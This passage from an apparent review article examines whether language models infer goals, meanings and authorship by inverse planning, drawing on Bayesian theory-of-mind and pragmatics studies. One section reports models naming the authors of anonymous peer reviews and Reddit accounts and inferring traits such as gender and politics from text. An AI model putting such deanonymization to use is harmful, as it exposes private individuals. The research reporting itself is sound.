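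GPT-OSS-20B could have scored 97% without inverse planning. When all the actions are visible, the agent has already reached its goal, so a model can keep track of where the blocks are and check which goal on the list describes the result. GPT-OSS-20B's explanations suggest that it did something like this with partial evidence too, scoring each goal by how many of its conditions already held. That method doesn't take into account whether the agent took an efficient route or what else it could have done. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's 45% with every action visible mainly reflects a failure to keep track of the blocks, and is little evidence of how it understands goals.

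The intermediate rows are a better test of inference, but the prompt put the models at a disadvantage there because it didn't mention that actions might be missing from the middle of the sequence. Some models detected that the visible actions were impossible in that order. GPT-OSS-20B responded to one such problem by giving every goal the same probability.

### What adding a planner reveals

Several researchers have combined a language model with a separate program for Bayesian inference. If the combination does better than the language model alone, what we can conclude about the model's failures depends on which part of the task the program takes over.

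*The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, from 2023, uses GPT-3.5 only to translate a story about a game show into code. An inverse planner then infers which trophy the contestant is trying to reach. On 18 stories, the planner's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when those models answered directly. In one story, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and the bronze is five steps south, and Alice walks four steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze, since she had walked past the silver, and the planner gave the same answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favored the silver.

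GPT-3.5 described the situation well enough for a planner to solve it, but its own answers were almost unrelated to people's. The planner also supplied knowledge of efficient routes, which GPT-3.5 may have lacked. The gain from using the planner therefore shows that these two models were not doing inverse planning well, but not whether they lacked a forward model or failed to invert the one they had.

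Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, separated these two possibilities by using the language model as the forward model. For each hypothesis about what an agent prefers, the language model estimates how likely the agent would be to take each available action. Bayes' rule then combines these estimates with the action the agent took.

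Their main example resembles the food-truck study. An agent starts where it can see that a Chinese restaurant is open. It walks on until it can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then goes back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that it likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o chose among 20 hypotheses, so random guessing would give this one a probability of 5%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when answering directly, and 48.4% when Bayes' rule was applied to its own estimates. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, the method using Bayes' rule correctly gave this hypothesis only 0.3%.

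Two other step-by-step prompting methods made GPT-4o more confident that the agent liked Chinese food best. An observer would make this kind of mistake if they had learned that people in tea shops tend to want tea but didn't consider why someone would take a longer route to get there.

Bayes' rule adds no knowledge about people, so if applying it to a model's own predictions gives much better inferences than the model gives when asked, the model's direct answers were not the ones its predictions implied. Gelpí and colleagues in effect ran an agreement test, and GPT-4o failed it again, this time with a clearly good forward model. Across ten different paths, the combined method's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an exact inverse planner. None of the seven language models they tried gave direct answers that were significantly correlated with the planner's.

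GPT-4o could carry out the steps of inverse planning when asked to, but didn't do so by default. When the researchers gave it the table of its own estimates and asked it to apply Bayes' rule, it did as well as the program, though some smaller models did worse. GPT-4o's answers were also significantly correlated with the exact ones when it carried out all the steps in a single response, as long as the prompt spelled those steps out. A general instruction to think step by step wasn't enough. Some of the full method's gain may also come from additional computation, since it asks the model about each hypothesis separately and has it reason about the agent's view of the situation first.

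Another example tests whether the inference depends on the agent's alternatives. Carol is planning a surprise party for her coworker Alice and wants to know what food she likes. Carol observes four meals. At three of them, illness, location or a lack of other options leads Alice to eat something she doesn't especially like. At the other, she chooses Thai food. Answering directly, GPT-4o put 62% of its probability on plain or comfort food and only 5% on Thai and Indian food, which Alice likes. The combined method put 37% on those two. It estimated what someone who loves Thai food would eat when none was available, so the plain meals had little effect on its answer.

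The explicit step doesn't fix every problem. On 300 questions about people searching for things in an apartment, GPT-4 answered 34% correctly on its own and 67.5% with the combined method. People answered 74% correctly. Most of GPT-4's gain came from questions where the person had just updated a belief, on which its accuracy rose from 3% to 80%. On questions where the person had a false belief, it rose only from 43% to 47%, while people reached 77%. Applying Bayes' rule can't correct a model's poor predictions of what a mistaken person would do.

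### Language models as a source of possible goals

Inverse planners need a list of goals to consider. In most studies of people, the researchers write this list, but a language model can write it instead. GPT-4o wrote the 20 hypotheses about the restaurants, including some that a researcher might not have thought of, such as a preference that depends on the agent's plans after lunch. Other methods use the language model only to predict actions. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), for example, takes the probability of each action from a language model and uses a Bayesian program to compare the hypotheses.

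Knowing which goals are common is useful when there is little evidence. In the planning problems, GPT-4o was about as accurate as the landmark method after a tenth of the actions, although GPT-4o needed more guesses. But a strong prior can outweigh the evidence from someone's actions. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may propose stereotyped goals, and that inference can then entrench them. Given a landlord's letter about rent control, for example, a model might assume that the landlord opposes it and interpret an argument in favor as sarcasm.

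A model that recognizes goals directly could also have a good sense of which goals are common. It can learn that people who visit restaurants want food, or that landlords dislike rent control, without any idea of how wanting something leads to action. Evidence of a forward model, which predicts actions from goals, is more informative, because the prediction has to change when there is a new obstacle to the same goal. GPT-4o's estimates in the restaurant task did change in this way. If the text already states the author's goal, a language model with such a forward model could predict well without inferring anything.

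### Training a model to infer preferences

An assistant that recommends flights should get better with each choice it observes. A user who picks a flight that is both cheaper and earlier may care about price or departure time, and further choices would show which. In *Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2024) found that Google's Gemma 2 performed no better or worse as it received more information about a user's preferences. If a language model doesn't combine its predictions into an inference by default, training might teach it to.

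In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), the same researchers trained language models on this kind of task. The models learned to imitate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model, including the guesses it makes while it is still uncertain (van Steenkiste and Linzen, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, 2026). These early guesses are often wrong, but they contain information about how much each choice should change an observer's mind, which a list of correct answers would leave out.

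*Who Knows What* (2026) describes a related method that rewards a model during training based on a planner's estimate of how likely an agent's actions are. The aim is for the model to infer mental states in a single pass, without running a planner each time. Baker and colleagues suggested that this kind of learned approximation might underlie human judgments, and it would suit a model that has to predict the next word without reasoning first.

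Success at this kind of training would show that a language model can learn to give a Bayesian's answers, but not that it learns to do so from ordinary text. In Bayesian teaching, the training signal comes from a program that already does the inference. In the other method, it comes from a planner that estimates how likely each action is, which amounts to supplying the forward model. A base model, by contrast, is trained only to predict the next word, which the author's goal usually affects only slightly.

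## Inferring what a speaker meant from the words chosen

A listener can treat a speaker's choice of words as an action and infer from it what the speaker meant. Of the kinds of inverse planning that researchers have tested, this is the closest to inferring an author's goals and beliefs from text. It also suits language models better than tasks involving mazes and fruit boxes, because the models' training data consist of word choices.

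### The rational speech acts model

The best-known mathematical account of this inference is the rational speech acts model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) illustrates it with a game. A speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of these objects in mind and may say one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue", and the listener has to guess the object.

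The model starts with a literal listener, who knows what the words mean but doesn't think about the speaker. This listener rules out the objects that the word doesn't fit:

L₀(o | w) ∝ P(o) if word w is true of object o, and 0 otherwise

If the three objects are equally likely beforehand, "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle a probability of 0.5 each, while "circle" gives the blue circle a probability of 1.

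The second step is a speaker who wants the literal listener to pick the right object. The speaker follows the softmax rule, and the utility of a word is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives to the right object. The rule then simplifies to

S(w | o) = L₀(o | w)^α / Σ L₀(o | w′)^α

The sum runs over the words the speaker could have said, and α plays the role that β played for the customer choosing a shop. With α = 1, the speaker chooses words with these probabilities:

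| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

In the last step, a second listener inverts this speaker with Bayes' rule:

L₁(o | w) = S(w | o) P(o) / Σ S(w | o′) P(o′)

When the speaker says "blue", the probability that they mean the blue square is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.33) = 0.6. The probability that they mean the blue circle is only 0.4, because a speaker who meant it would probably have said "circle".

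Now suppose the speaker is a child who hasn't learned the word "circle", and the listener knows this. A child who means the blue circle has to say "blue", so the probability that the child means the blue square falls to 0.50 / (0.50 + 1) = 0.33. The objects and the word are the same, but the listener now favors the circle. Someone who had only learned that "blue" tends to mean the square in scenes like this one would still put that probability at 0.6.

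People make this inference only weakly. Franke and colleagues had 302 people play text versions of the game, choosing words in two rounds and interpreting them in two others. The α that best fitted their choice of words was 3.1, meaning they picked the more informative word about 90% of the time, random errors aside. The α that best fitted their interpretations was only 0.7, which implies a probability of 0.57 for the blue square. A listener who knew how reliably these speakers chose their words would have given it 0.83. As a group, people would therefore fail a strict version of the agreement test that GPT-4o failed on stories about Jason. A perfect inverse planner would give different answers from people in this game, so answering as people do and doing inverse planning are different abilities.

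GPT-3.5 did neither reliably. Franke and colleagues gave it the same games, which had the same logical structure and differed only in the colors, shapes, textures and order of the options. GPT-3.5's probabilities changed with these details in ways that people's choices did not. Averaging over all the games hid much of this variation, and under one of three averaging methods, the model's results matched people's in both speaking and listening. A model can therefore match people's average answers even if irrelevant details affect its own.

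### A kettle that cost $10,000

If Bob says that his new kettle cost $10,000, listeners conclude that it was expensive but not that it cost $10,000. An extended version of the rational speech acts model explains this by adding the speaker's goal as a hidden variable. Bob may want to convey the price, his annoyance at it, or both. If he only wants to convey annoyance, he doesn't mind that the literal price is wrong as long as the listener concludes that he is annoyed. The listener knows that kettles rarely cost $10,000, and so infers that the price was ordinary, that Bob is annoyed, and that he chose his words to convey that annoyance. *(RSA)^2* (2025) takes a related approach to figurative language. It treats the speaker's rhetorical strategy as the hidden variable and uses a language model to write the alternative utterances.

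Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on statements about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible prices with those people gave. The correlations were between 0.37 and 0.53, and the models mostly took the numbers too literally. People are slightly more inclined to take "$51" as exact than "$50", since a speaker giving a rough figure would have rounded. The models were much more inclined to take "$50" as exact.

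The models could supply the estimates needed for good interpretations. Their estimates of what a kettle is likely to cost, and of how likely a buyer is to find a given price expensive, correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.97. The researchers used the extended rational speech acts model to combine each language model's estimates with its predictions of what Bob would say given his goal and the true price. The results correlated with human interpretations at 0.76 to 0.80, much more strongly than the language models' direct answers did. Part of the gain may come from fitting two of the calculation's settings to human data. In the restaurant task, GPT-4o's predictions also implied better inferences than its direct answers.

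The researchers also gave the models a worked example of the reasoning. An example that covered only the typical price of a toaster raised the correlations to between 0.60 and 0.77, while one that covered only the speaker's goals raised them to between 0.47 and 0.55. A model can replace an implausible price with a plausible one without considering why the speaker exaggerated, so better answers about exaggeration needn't come from better inferences about the speaker.

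### Does the speaker think it is true?

If Paul asks "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?", he seems to take it for granted that Julian does. Replacing "know" with "think" would remove that suggestion. Linguists call this kind of inference about a speaker's beliefs a projection inference, because the speaker still seems committed to the claim even though it is inside a question.

Pan and Bergen (2025), in *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, compared language models with a rational speech acts model on this task. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o a fact, such as that Julian is Cuban or that Julian is German, followed by Paul's question. Each model rated from 0 to 1 how certain Paul was that Julian danced salsa. The facts matter because people are less willing to conclude that a speaker believes something unlikely. The study used 20 claims like this one and 20 verbs,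 all taken from an earlier experiment with people.

The rational speech acts model covers only "know" and "think". Its speaker chooses among five questions: the plain "Does Julian dance salsa?" and four versions that use "know" or "think" about Julian dancing or not dancing. Longer and negated questions carry a larger penalty. Its listener takes a weighted mix of what the speaker's choice implies and what was likely beforehand, with weights that depend on the verb. The standard model instead multiplies the two, following Bayes' rule.

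For these two verbs, the rational speech acts model predicted variation in human ratings better than any of the language models. Its Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit where lower is better, was 222, compared with 309 for GPT-4, 342 for GPT-4o and 380 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding the rational speech acts model's predictions to those of any language model significantly improved the fit, but the reverse did not. Pan and Bergen suggest that inferring a speaker's beliefs may therefore require explicit representations of beliefs, and that partial representations of the kind Andreas describes are not enough to predict people fully.

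The evidence for this is weaker than the fit suggests. The researchers set three parameters of the rational speech acts model using human ratings of the same kind of inference, but used the language models as they were. The comparison also allowed them to rescale each model's ratings, which hid that the rational speech acts model's average for "think" was 0.22 too high, about as far off as the language models' averages were too low. For "know", GPT-4's average almost exactly matched people's. A language model that predicts human ratings poorly may also still represent the speaker's beliefs but use them badly in its answers, as the models did with prices. Pan and Bergen acknowledge that their results depend on the prompts they used and on one particular rational speech acts model.

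### Sentences about what someone believes

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) studies how people judge sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 may contain a red key". Participants watched a player search boxes in a maze for keys that would let the player reach a gem. Some participants wrote sentences about the player's beliefs, and others rated at several points during the search how likely the sentences were to be true.

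The researchers' model, LaBToM, uses a small language model to translate each sentence into a formula about probabilities. "Believes" means that the player gives the claim a probability of at least 0.75, "may" at least 0.30, and "must" at least 0.95. An inverse planner then infers the player's probable beliefs from their moves, and LaBToM uses these to score the sentence. For example, if the player walks away from box 3 to look in box 2, people and LaBToM both rate it more likely than not that the player thinks box 3 is empty. Both lower that rating when the player finds nothing in box 2 and heads for box 3.

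| Model | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| LaBToM | 0.76 |
| LaBToM without planning for keys | 0.40 |
| LaBToM with a player who already knows where the keys are | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, best version | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best version | 0.23 |

GPT-4o did best when given a picture of the maze, a written account of what the player did, and people's ratings of four other sentences about the same scene. Even then, it gave high ratings to many sentences that people found unlikely. It probably had some trouble following the maze, since a fuller written account raised its correlation from 0.28 to 0.48 before it saw any human ratings. The best version of GPT-4o also did better than the version of LaBToM that leaves out planning for keys. The researchers chose LaBToM's thresholds to fit people's ratings, which gave it an advantage.

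LaBToM applies inverse planning to the player's moves but not to the sentence. Its definition of "may" still applies when the player is certain that the key is in the box. A reader would normally infer that the player isn't certain, because the writer could have said "must". Ying and colleagues list this kind of reasoning about word choice among the things still to be added to their model. The comparison is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o was poor at inferring beliefs from movements, but little evidence of how well it infers what a writer meant.

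### Right answers without the speaker

"Some places nail them for tax" implies that not all places do, since a speaker who thought they all did would have said so. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 271 items with implications of this and other kinds, asking whether the implied claim was true. Gemma 3 27B got every "some" item right, as people did. But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B did too when the researchers removed the sentence and asked only about the implied claim. "Not all places do this" is usually a safe guess even without the sentence, so a perfect score on these items is no evidence that a model inferred anything from the speaker's choice of words.

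The models did much worse on implications from real telephone conversations, for example that a couple who live near a golf course play golf near their home. The best model scored 60%, compared with 78% for people, and most models did worse than chance. However, people and models were scored differently. The researchers counted a person as accepting an implication if their rating was above their own average, which included ratings of items where the speaker then withdrew the implication. A model had to rate the claim more likely true than false, which is harder to justify for something a speaker only hinted at.

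They also tested whether models change their answers when the speaker adds a remark. GPT-5.4 kept its answer after 96% of irrelevant remarks, but moved in the right direction after only 32% of remarks that strengthened the implication and 32% of those that weakened it. The method probably exaggerates this failure, because the researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence by asking each question ten times, and a model that already answered "true" all ten times couldn't show an increase.

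Questions about implications may also measure something different from prediction. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small models on 60 pairs of words such as "good" and "excellent". Cho asked the models what follows from "The movie is good", and also measured whether they gave a higher probability to "The movie is not excellent" or "The movie is excellent" as the next sentence. The two measures were only weakly correlated, typically between 0.10 and 0.25. Qwen2 models often scored close to 100% when choosing between the two interpretations, but very low on next-sentence probability. People seldom spell out what they have just implied, so a model that predicts text well might give the implied sentence a low probability even if it recognized the implication.

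Even language models that interpret words much as people do tend to be overconfident. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) uses a party game in which a speaker gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale. One speaker gave the clue "early winter" for 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and people's guesses averaged 76. The best models' average guesses correlated with people's at above 0.9, but their guesses varied much less. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports something similar for sentences with "only", where the language model gave the top rating every time and people averaged 4.31 out of 5. Such overconfidence makes a model's predictions worse even when the model has identified the most likely meaning.

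The models were worse at giving clues than at interpreting them. People guessing from Qwen3 32B's clues missed the number by 15.5 on average, compared with 9.0 for clues written by people. Generating several clues and favoring those that a simulated listener would interpret correctly reduced the error to 11.9. Qwen3 32B could thus predict how a listener would respond, but didn't fully use this ability when choosing its words.

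### Changing what the speaker could have said

None of these results shows that a language model considers what the speaker left unsaid. To test this, an experimenter would keep the words the same and change the speaker's options, as with the child who doesn't know the word "circle". *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) explains why the options should matter. A listener who hears that a student is intelligent has reason to conclude that the student isn't brilliant only if the speaker would probably have said "brilliant" had it been true. The study used language models to estimate which alternatives people expect, in order to predict people's inferences.

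Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, used language models to generate such alternatives within larger programs that carry out the remaining steps by explicit rules. The models reliably suggested suitable alternatives, though they were better at giving intuitive judgments about them than at applying formal measures. A model that can list what else a speaker might have said does not necessarily consider those alternatives when it interprets the speaker's words.

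As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have varied a speaker's options while keeping the utterance the same, and measured how a language model's interpretation changed. *On the Same Wavelength?* comes closest. It added a rational speech acts calculation to the models' guesses, and found that varying the alternative clues in that calculation made little difference. But it didn't tell the models that the speaker had different clues to choose from.

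An experimenter could easily run the test with a written text. Suppose David fills in a reference form for Linda and ticks "good". One version of the form has boxes for "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent", while in the other "good" is the highest box. An inverse planner should rate Linda lower after reading the first form than after reading the second. To test prediction directly, the experimenter could have a base model continue the text and count how often the employer hires her in the continuations.

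A model might pass this test by direct recognition, because many people have written about forms like these. The experimenter could make that less likely by inventing words for the ratings and defining them in the prompt. The experimenter could also add the agreement test. If the model is doing inverse planning, adding the "excellent" box should lower its estimate of Linda by as much as its own predictions of David's choice imply, even if people would lower their estimates by less.

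## Identifying an author from a text

Most of the speakers in these experiments are invented, so researchers can't check a model's inferences about them against a real person. Real authors have names, ages and opinions on record, so researchers can use their texts to test how much a model can infer about someone from writing alone.

### Naming the writer

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no samples of anyone's writing. They had to list their observations about the text before naming an author. To rule out memorized answers, the researchers used reviews whose authorship had never been public, and texts that appeared online after the models' training data ended.

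The largest collection was 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum within a year.

Models can also recognize text written by other models. Claude Opus 5.5, released two months before Fable 5.2, named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only 20% of those from eight other companies. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Desai and colleagues suggest that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on Claude's output. Whatever the cause, Opus 5.5 attributed text from a source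 it didn't know to a familiar one with a similar style.

### Topic and style

An expert can often guess who wrote a paper from its subject. To measure how much the subject reveals, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked it to name two people who work on the problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When asked who wrote the paper after reading the full text, Opus 5.5 named an author 76% of the time.

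Much of the models' success at identifying who wrote a paper therefore comes from its subject. The full text adds evidence of style, but also content such as citations. Fable 5.2 named an author for 72% of the papers that cited their authors' own work and 42% of those that didn't. The subject helps much less with published peer reviews. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2% of the time from the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, compared with 28% from the review itself.

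The researchers also had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style but keep the content. Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 35% to 31% on papers and from 41% to 16% on private reviews. Style seems to matter much more for identifying who wrote a review than who wrote a paper, though only six people wrote the reviews, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

### Familiarity with the writer

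Desai and colleagues gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate how familiar it was with that person. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews written by people it gave the highest rating, and for none of those written by people it gave the lowest. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit account at its lowest and highest settings for written reasoning.

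| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the account | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |

The second row covers only 19 accounts, but Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gained most on accounts they knew a little. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall obscure facts more than well-known ones. Another result suggests that recall is the difficulty. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. Since 84% of those reviews were by people on the list, Fable 5.2 chose correctly about 90% of the time when the right name was available. Many of the reviews it had failed to attribute must therefore have contained enough clues to pick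 the author from the list.

The near-zero accuracy for unfamiliar writers shows that naming an author depends on already knowing about them. Models could still be inferring these writers' goals and beliefs, since even working out all of them wouldn't reveal a name.

The effect of familiarity also doesn't show how a model identifies the people it knows. The model could map a writer's habits directly to a name, or it could predict how each candidate would write and pick the one who best fits the text. Both methods require exposure to the writer's earlier work. Models' explanations look more like direct recognition. When Fable 5.2 identified one reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability*, its explanation included the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist view on whether economic growth makes people happier, and British spelling. These clues narrow down who the reviewer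 could be without explaining what the reviewer wanted the editor to do. This is only weak evidence, though, because a model's explanation may not describe how it actually reached the name.

The models' stated confidence also matters, because a good prediction depends on how probable each possible author is. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was at least 25%. On the public texts, its average confidence was 17% and its accuracy was 27%. Its confidence therefore helped separate good guesses from bad ones but was too low on average. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, had an average confidence of 43% and was right 5% of the time.

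### When the name is the next token

All these models are post-trained, and they were asked about the author. A base model can show the same knowledge without being asked. Many websites print the author's name right after a comment, so the model predicts the name as the next part of the text.

The evidence that language models can identify an author from a text comes from informal reports about GPT-4's base model, which circulated online by 2024. One user gave the model a forum comment followed by "comment by" and looked at the probabilities for the next token. The model assigned about 92% to the real author, a pseudonymous writer with more than 11,000 comments on that forum. For a less prolific participant in the same discussion, it assigned about 6% to the correct name.

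The 6% is about 1,100 times the probability the model gave her name when shown the other person's comment. Both comments responded to the same post, so the general topic can't explain much of the difference. For a weaker base model, the difference was only a factor of four.

These numbers come from a few comments by people who write a lot online, and users are more likely to report successes than failures. But they suggest a way to run the agreement test on real authors. Let c₁ be her comment and c₂ the other one. By Bayes' rule,

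P(her name | c₁) / P(her name | c₂) = [P(c₁ | her name) / P(c₁)] / [P(c₂ | her name) / P(c₂)]

The left side is the factor of 1,100. The right side compares how much her name raises the probability of each comment. If the model's predictions are consistent, putting her name before the comments should raise the probability of her own comment about 1,100 times as much as it raises the probability of the other. An experimenter could measure this by moving the name from the end of the text to the beginning. Direct recognition could also produce a match, because web pages print names both above and below comments and a model could learn each direction separately. A large mismatch would be evidence against a single forward model producing both the predictions of names and the predictions of comments.

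### What models infer about strangers

A model that can't name a writer may still infer some of the writer's traits. In an informal test from 2024, GPT-3.5 guessed the writer's gender from dating profile text correctly 86% of the time, and whether they had a college education 79% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 50% and 56%. But on sexual orientation, GPT-3.5 scored 67%, while always answering "straight" would have scored 93%. It seems to have relied too much on clues in the text and too little on how common each answer was.

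Inferences like these don't require a model of why people write as they do. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that simple classifiers, given numerical summaries of Reddit comments, could often detect the writer's gender and age, but detected personality less reliably.

Language models are also poor at inferring personality from text. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Coifman, 2025), three models estimated people's personalities from 555 interviews about recent experiences. Their estimates correlated at most 0.27 with the people's own questionnaire answers. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested five language models, including GPT-4, without giving them examples to learn from. None did better than the strongest systems from before large language models. The texts therefore contained at least some information about personality that was missing from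 the models' answers.

Political beliefs are easier to infer. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from their comments in forums that weren't about politics. It scored 0.61 when it saw a user's comments from one forum (chance is 0.5), and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgments about each user. GPT-4o was more confident when comments contained politically charged words, including cultural references such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". This kind of inference could be made with a table of author types, just by recording which words are common among people with which beliefs.

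An author's purpose is closer to what an inverse planner would infer. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied messages in which someone shares something with a model, such as a finished project, and wants either recognition or an evaluation. A probe could tell which one the sender wanted from the internal states of six models, and from those of base models as well. Kwon reports that this didn't depend on the surface wording. But three of the six models tended to respond to the surface of the message, for example by criticizing the code of someone who wanted recognition. Like Laubrock's models, they had information in their internal states that they didn't use in their answers. Both purposes are common, however, so a model could have learned to recognize them without inverse planning.

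Direct recognition and inverse planning should give different answers when an author has a reason to write differently from similar people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) uses three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", written by people aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting hockey season tickets. A model that associates formal writing with adults will match the answers to the wrong people, but one that accounts for the audience might infer that a teenager has good reason to write formally for a teacher.

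Random matching would get a third of the answers right. GPT-4o got 25% and DeepSeek V4 got 23%, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 63% and Claude Fable 5 got 94%. Lee then added a sentence telling the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy to 84% but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models.

The improvement may be evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can reason about a writer's purpose when prompted, but the example in the added sentence, a student writing for a teacher, nearly gives away the answer. Fable 5's accuracy fell to 69% when Lee told it that the answers came from a community-college biology exam. This information should have helped an inverse planner, because it explains why someone young would write formally. Three texts are too few to show how often models make such mistakes. Lee also chose the texts because they go against the usual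 pattern, so the association that misled the models here might help them elsewhere.

### Can models imitate the people they recognize?

If a model recognizes authors by inverting a forward model, it should also be able to write like them. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, and asked for two comments in each user's style. Opus 5.5 then tried to identify which user each imitation was based on, without being told the answer.

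| Type of account | Accounts | Opus 5.5 recognized at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Identified, but not rated familiar | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Recognition and imitation are correlated here, even among familiar accounts. This is partly a result of the design, because Opus 5.5 both wrote and judged the imitations. If it couldn't identify someone from their real comments, it would probably fail to identify them from a perfect imitation too. The 45% is more informative because it covers only accounts that Opus 5.5 could recognize. For more than half of them, neither imitation contained enough of what made the real comments recognizable. Two short comments may be too few to show everything Opus 5.5 can imitate, but the result doesn't suggest that it imitates people as well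 as it recognizes them.

In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) had Qwen 3 32B, an open model, write blog posts in the style of 50 ordinary bloggers. Depending on the method, the model received samples of the blogger's posts, a description of their style, or samples along with measurements of features such as sentence length. A separate program trained to recognize authorship then scored how similar the results were to the blogger's real posts.

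| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
| Imitations and the blogger's real posts | 0.494 to 0.508 |
| Posts written without information about the blogger's style, and the blogger's real posts | 0.484 |

By this measure, Qwen's imitations resembled their targets' writing less than two unrelated bloggers' writing resembled each other. The program still scored a pair of imitations of the same person higher than a pair of imitations of different people about 92% of the time. Topic may explain some of this, because the prompts summarized the target's own posts. Qwen's writing therefore varied with the person it was imitating, but moved only slightly toward that person's style.

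Sawant also had another language model, GLM-4 32B, list five distinctive traits for each blogger and check for them in the texts. It found 54% of these traits in imitations based on a description of the blogger's style, but only 43% in the blogger's own posts. A caricature can seem more typical of an author than the author's real writing, at least to a language model. This is another reason for caution about the imitations that Opus 5.5 recognized, which may have repeated a few habits that the model associates with a username.

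The gap between Qwen and the bloggers is evidence that Qwen has a poor forward model of individual style, but Sawant didn't test whether Qwen itself could recognize those bloggers. The gap may also be smaller in base models. Kang and colleagues found that post-training makes a model assign lower probability to human replies than to its own, and Qwen may have kept writing like an assistant despite instructions to write like someone else.

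### What an author's earlier texts add

Developers usually shuffle documents before training, so a model gets little practice at using one text to predict another by the same person. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) instead continued training Llama 3.1 8B on texts grouped by author and, where possible, ordered by date. The model learned to predict each token from the author's earlier writing as well as from the document so far.

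They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal states to predict, for example, the star rating that a reviewer gave a book. The original Llama scored 59.9 out of 100 from the review alone and 57.8 with the reviewer's earlier texts added. After training on grouped texts, it scored 61.9 with the earlier texts. Much of this improvement came from the additional data, since a version trained on the same documents without grouping them scored 61.2 from the review alone. The earlier texts helped more when the researchers trained the model for the rating task itself, raising the score from 65.3 to 69.2.

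Even an ideal Bayesian would predict better with more texts, because one harsh review could come from someone who is hard to please or from an enthusiast who happened to dislike the book. These gains therefore don't show that a model misses information about the author in a single text. But more information can't make an ideal Bayesian's predictions worse on average, so the original Llama's drop from 59.9 to 57.8 shows that the model was not combining the reviewer's history with the new review in a form that a simple classifier could use. Adding earlier texts to a prompt also gave mixed results.

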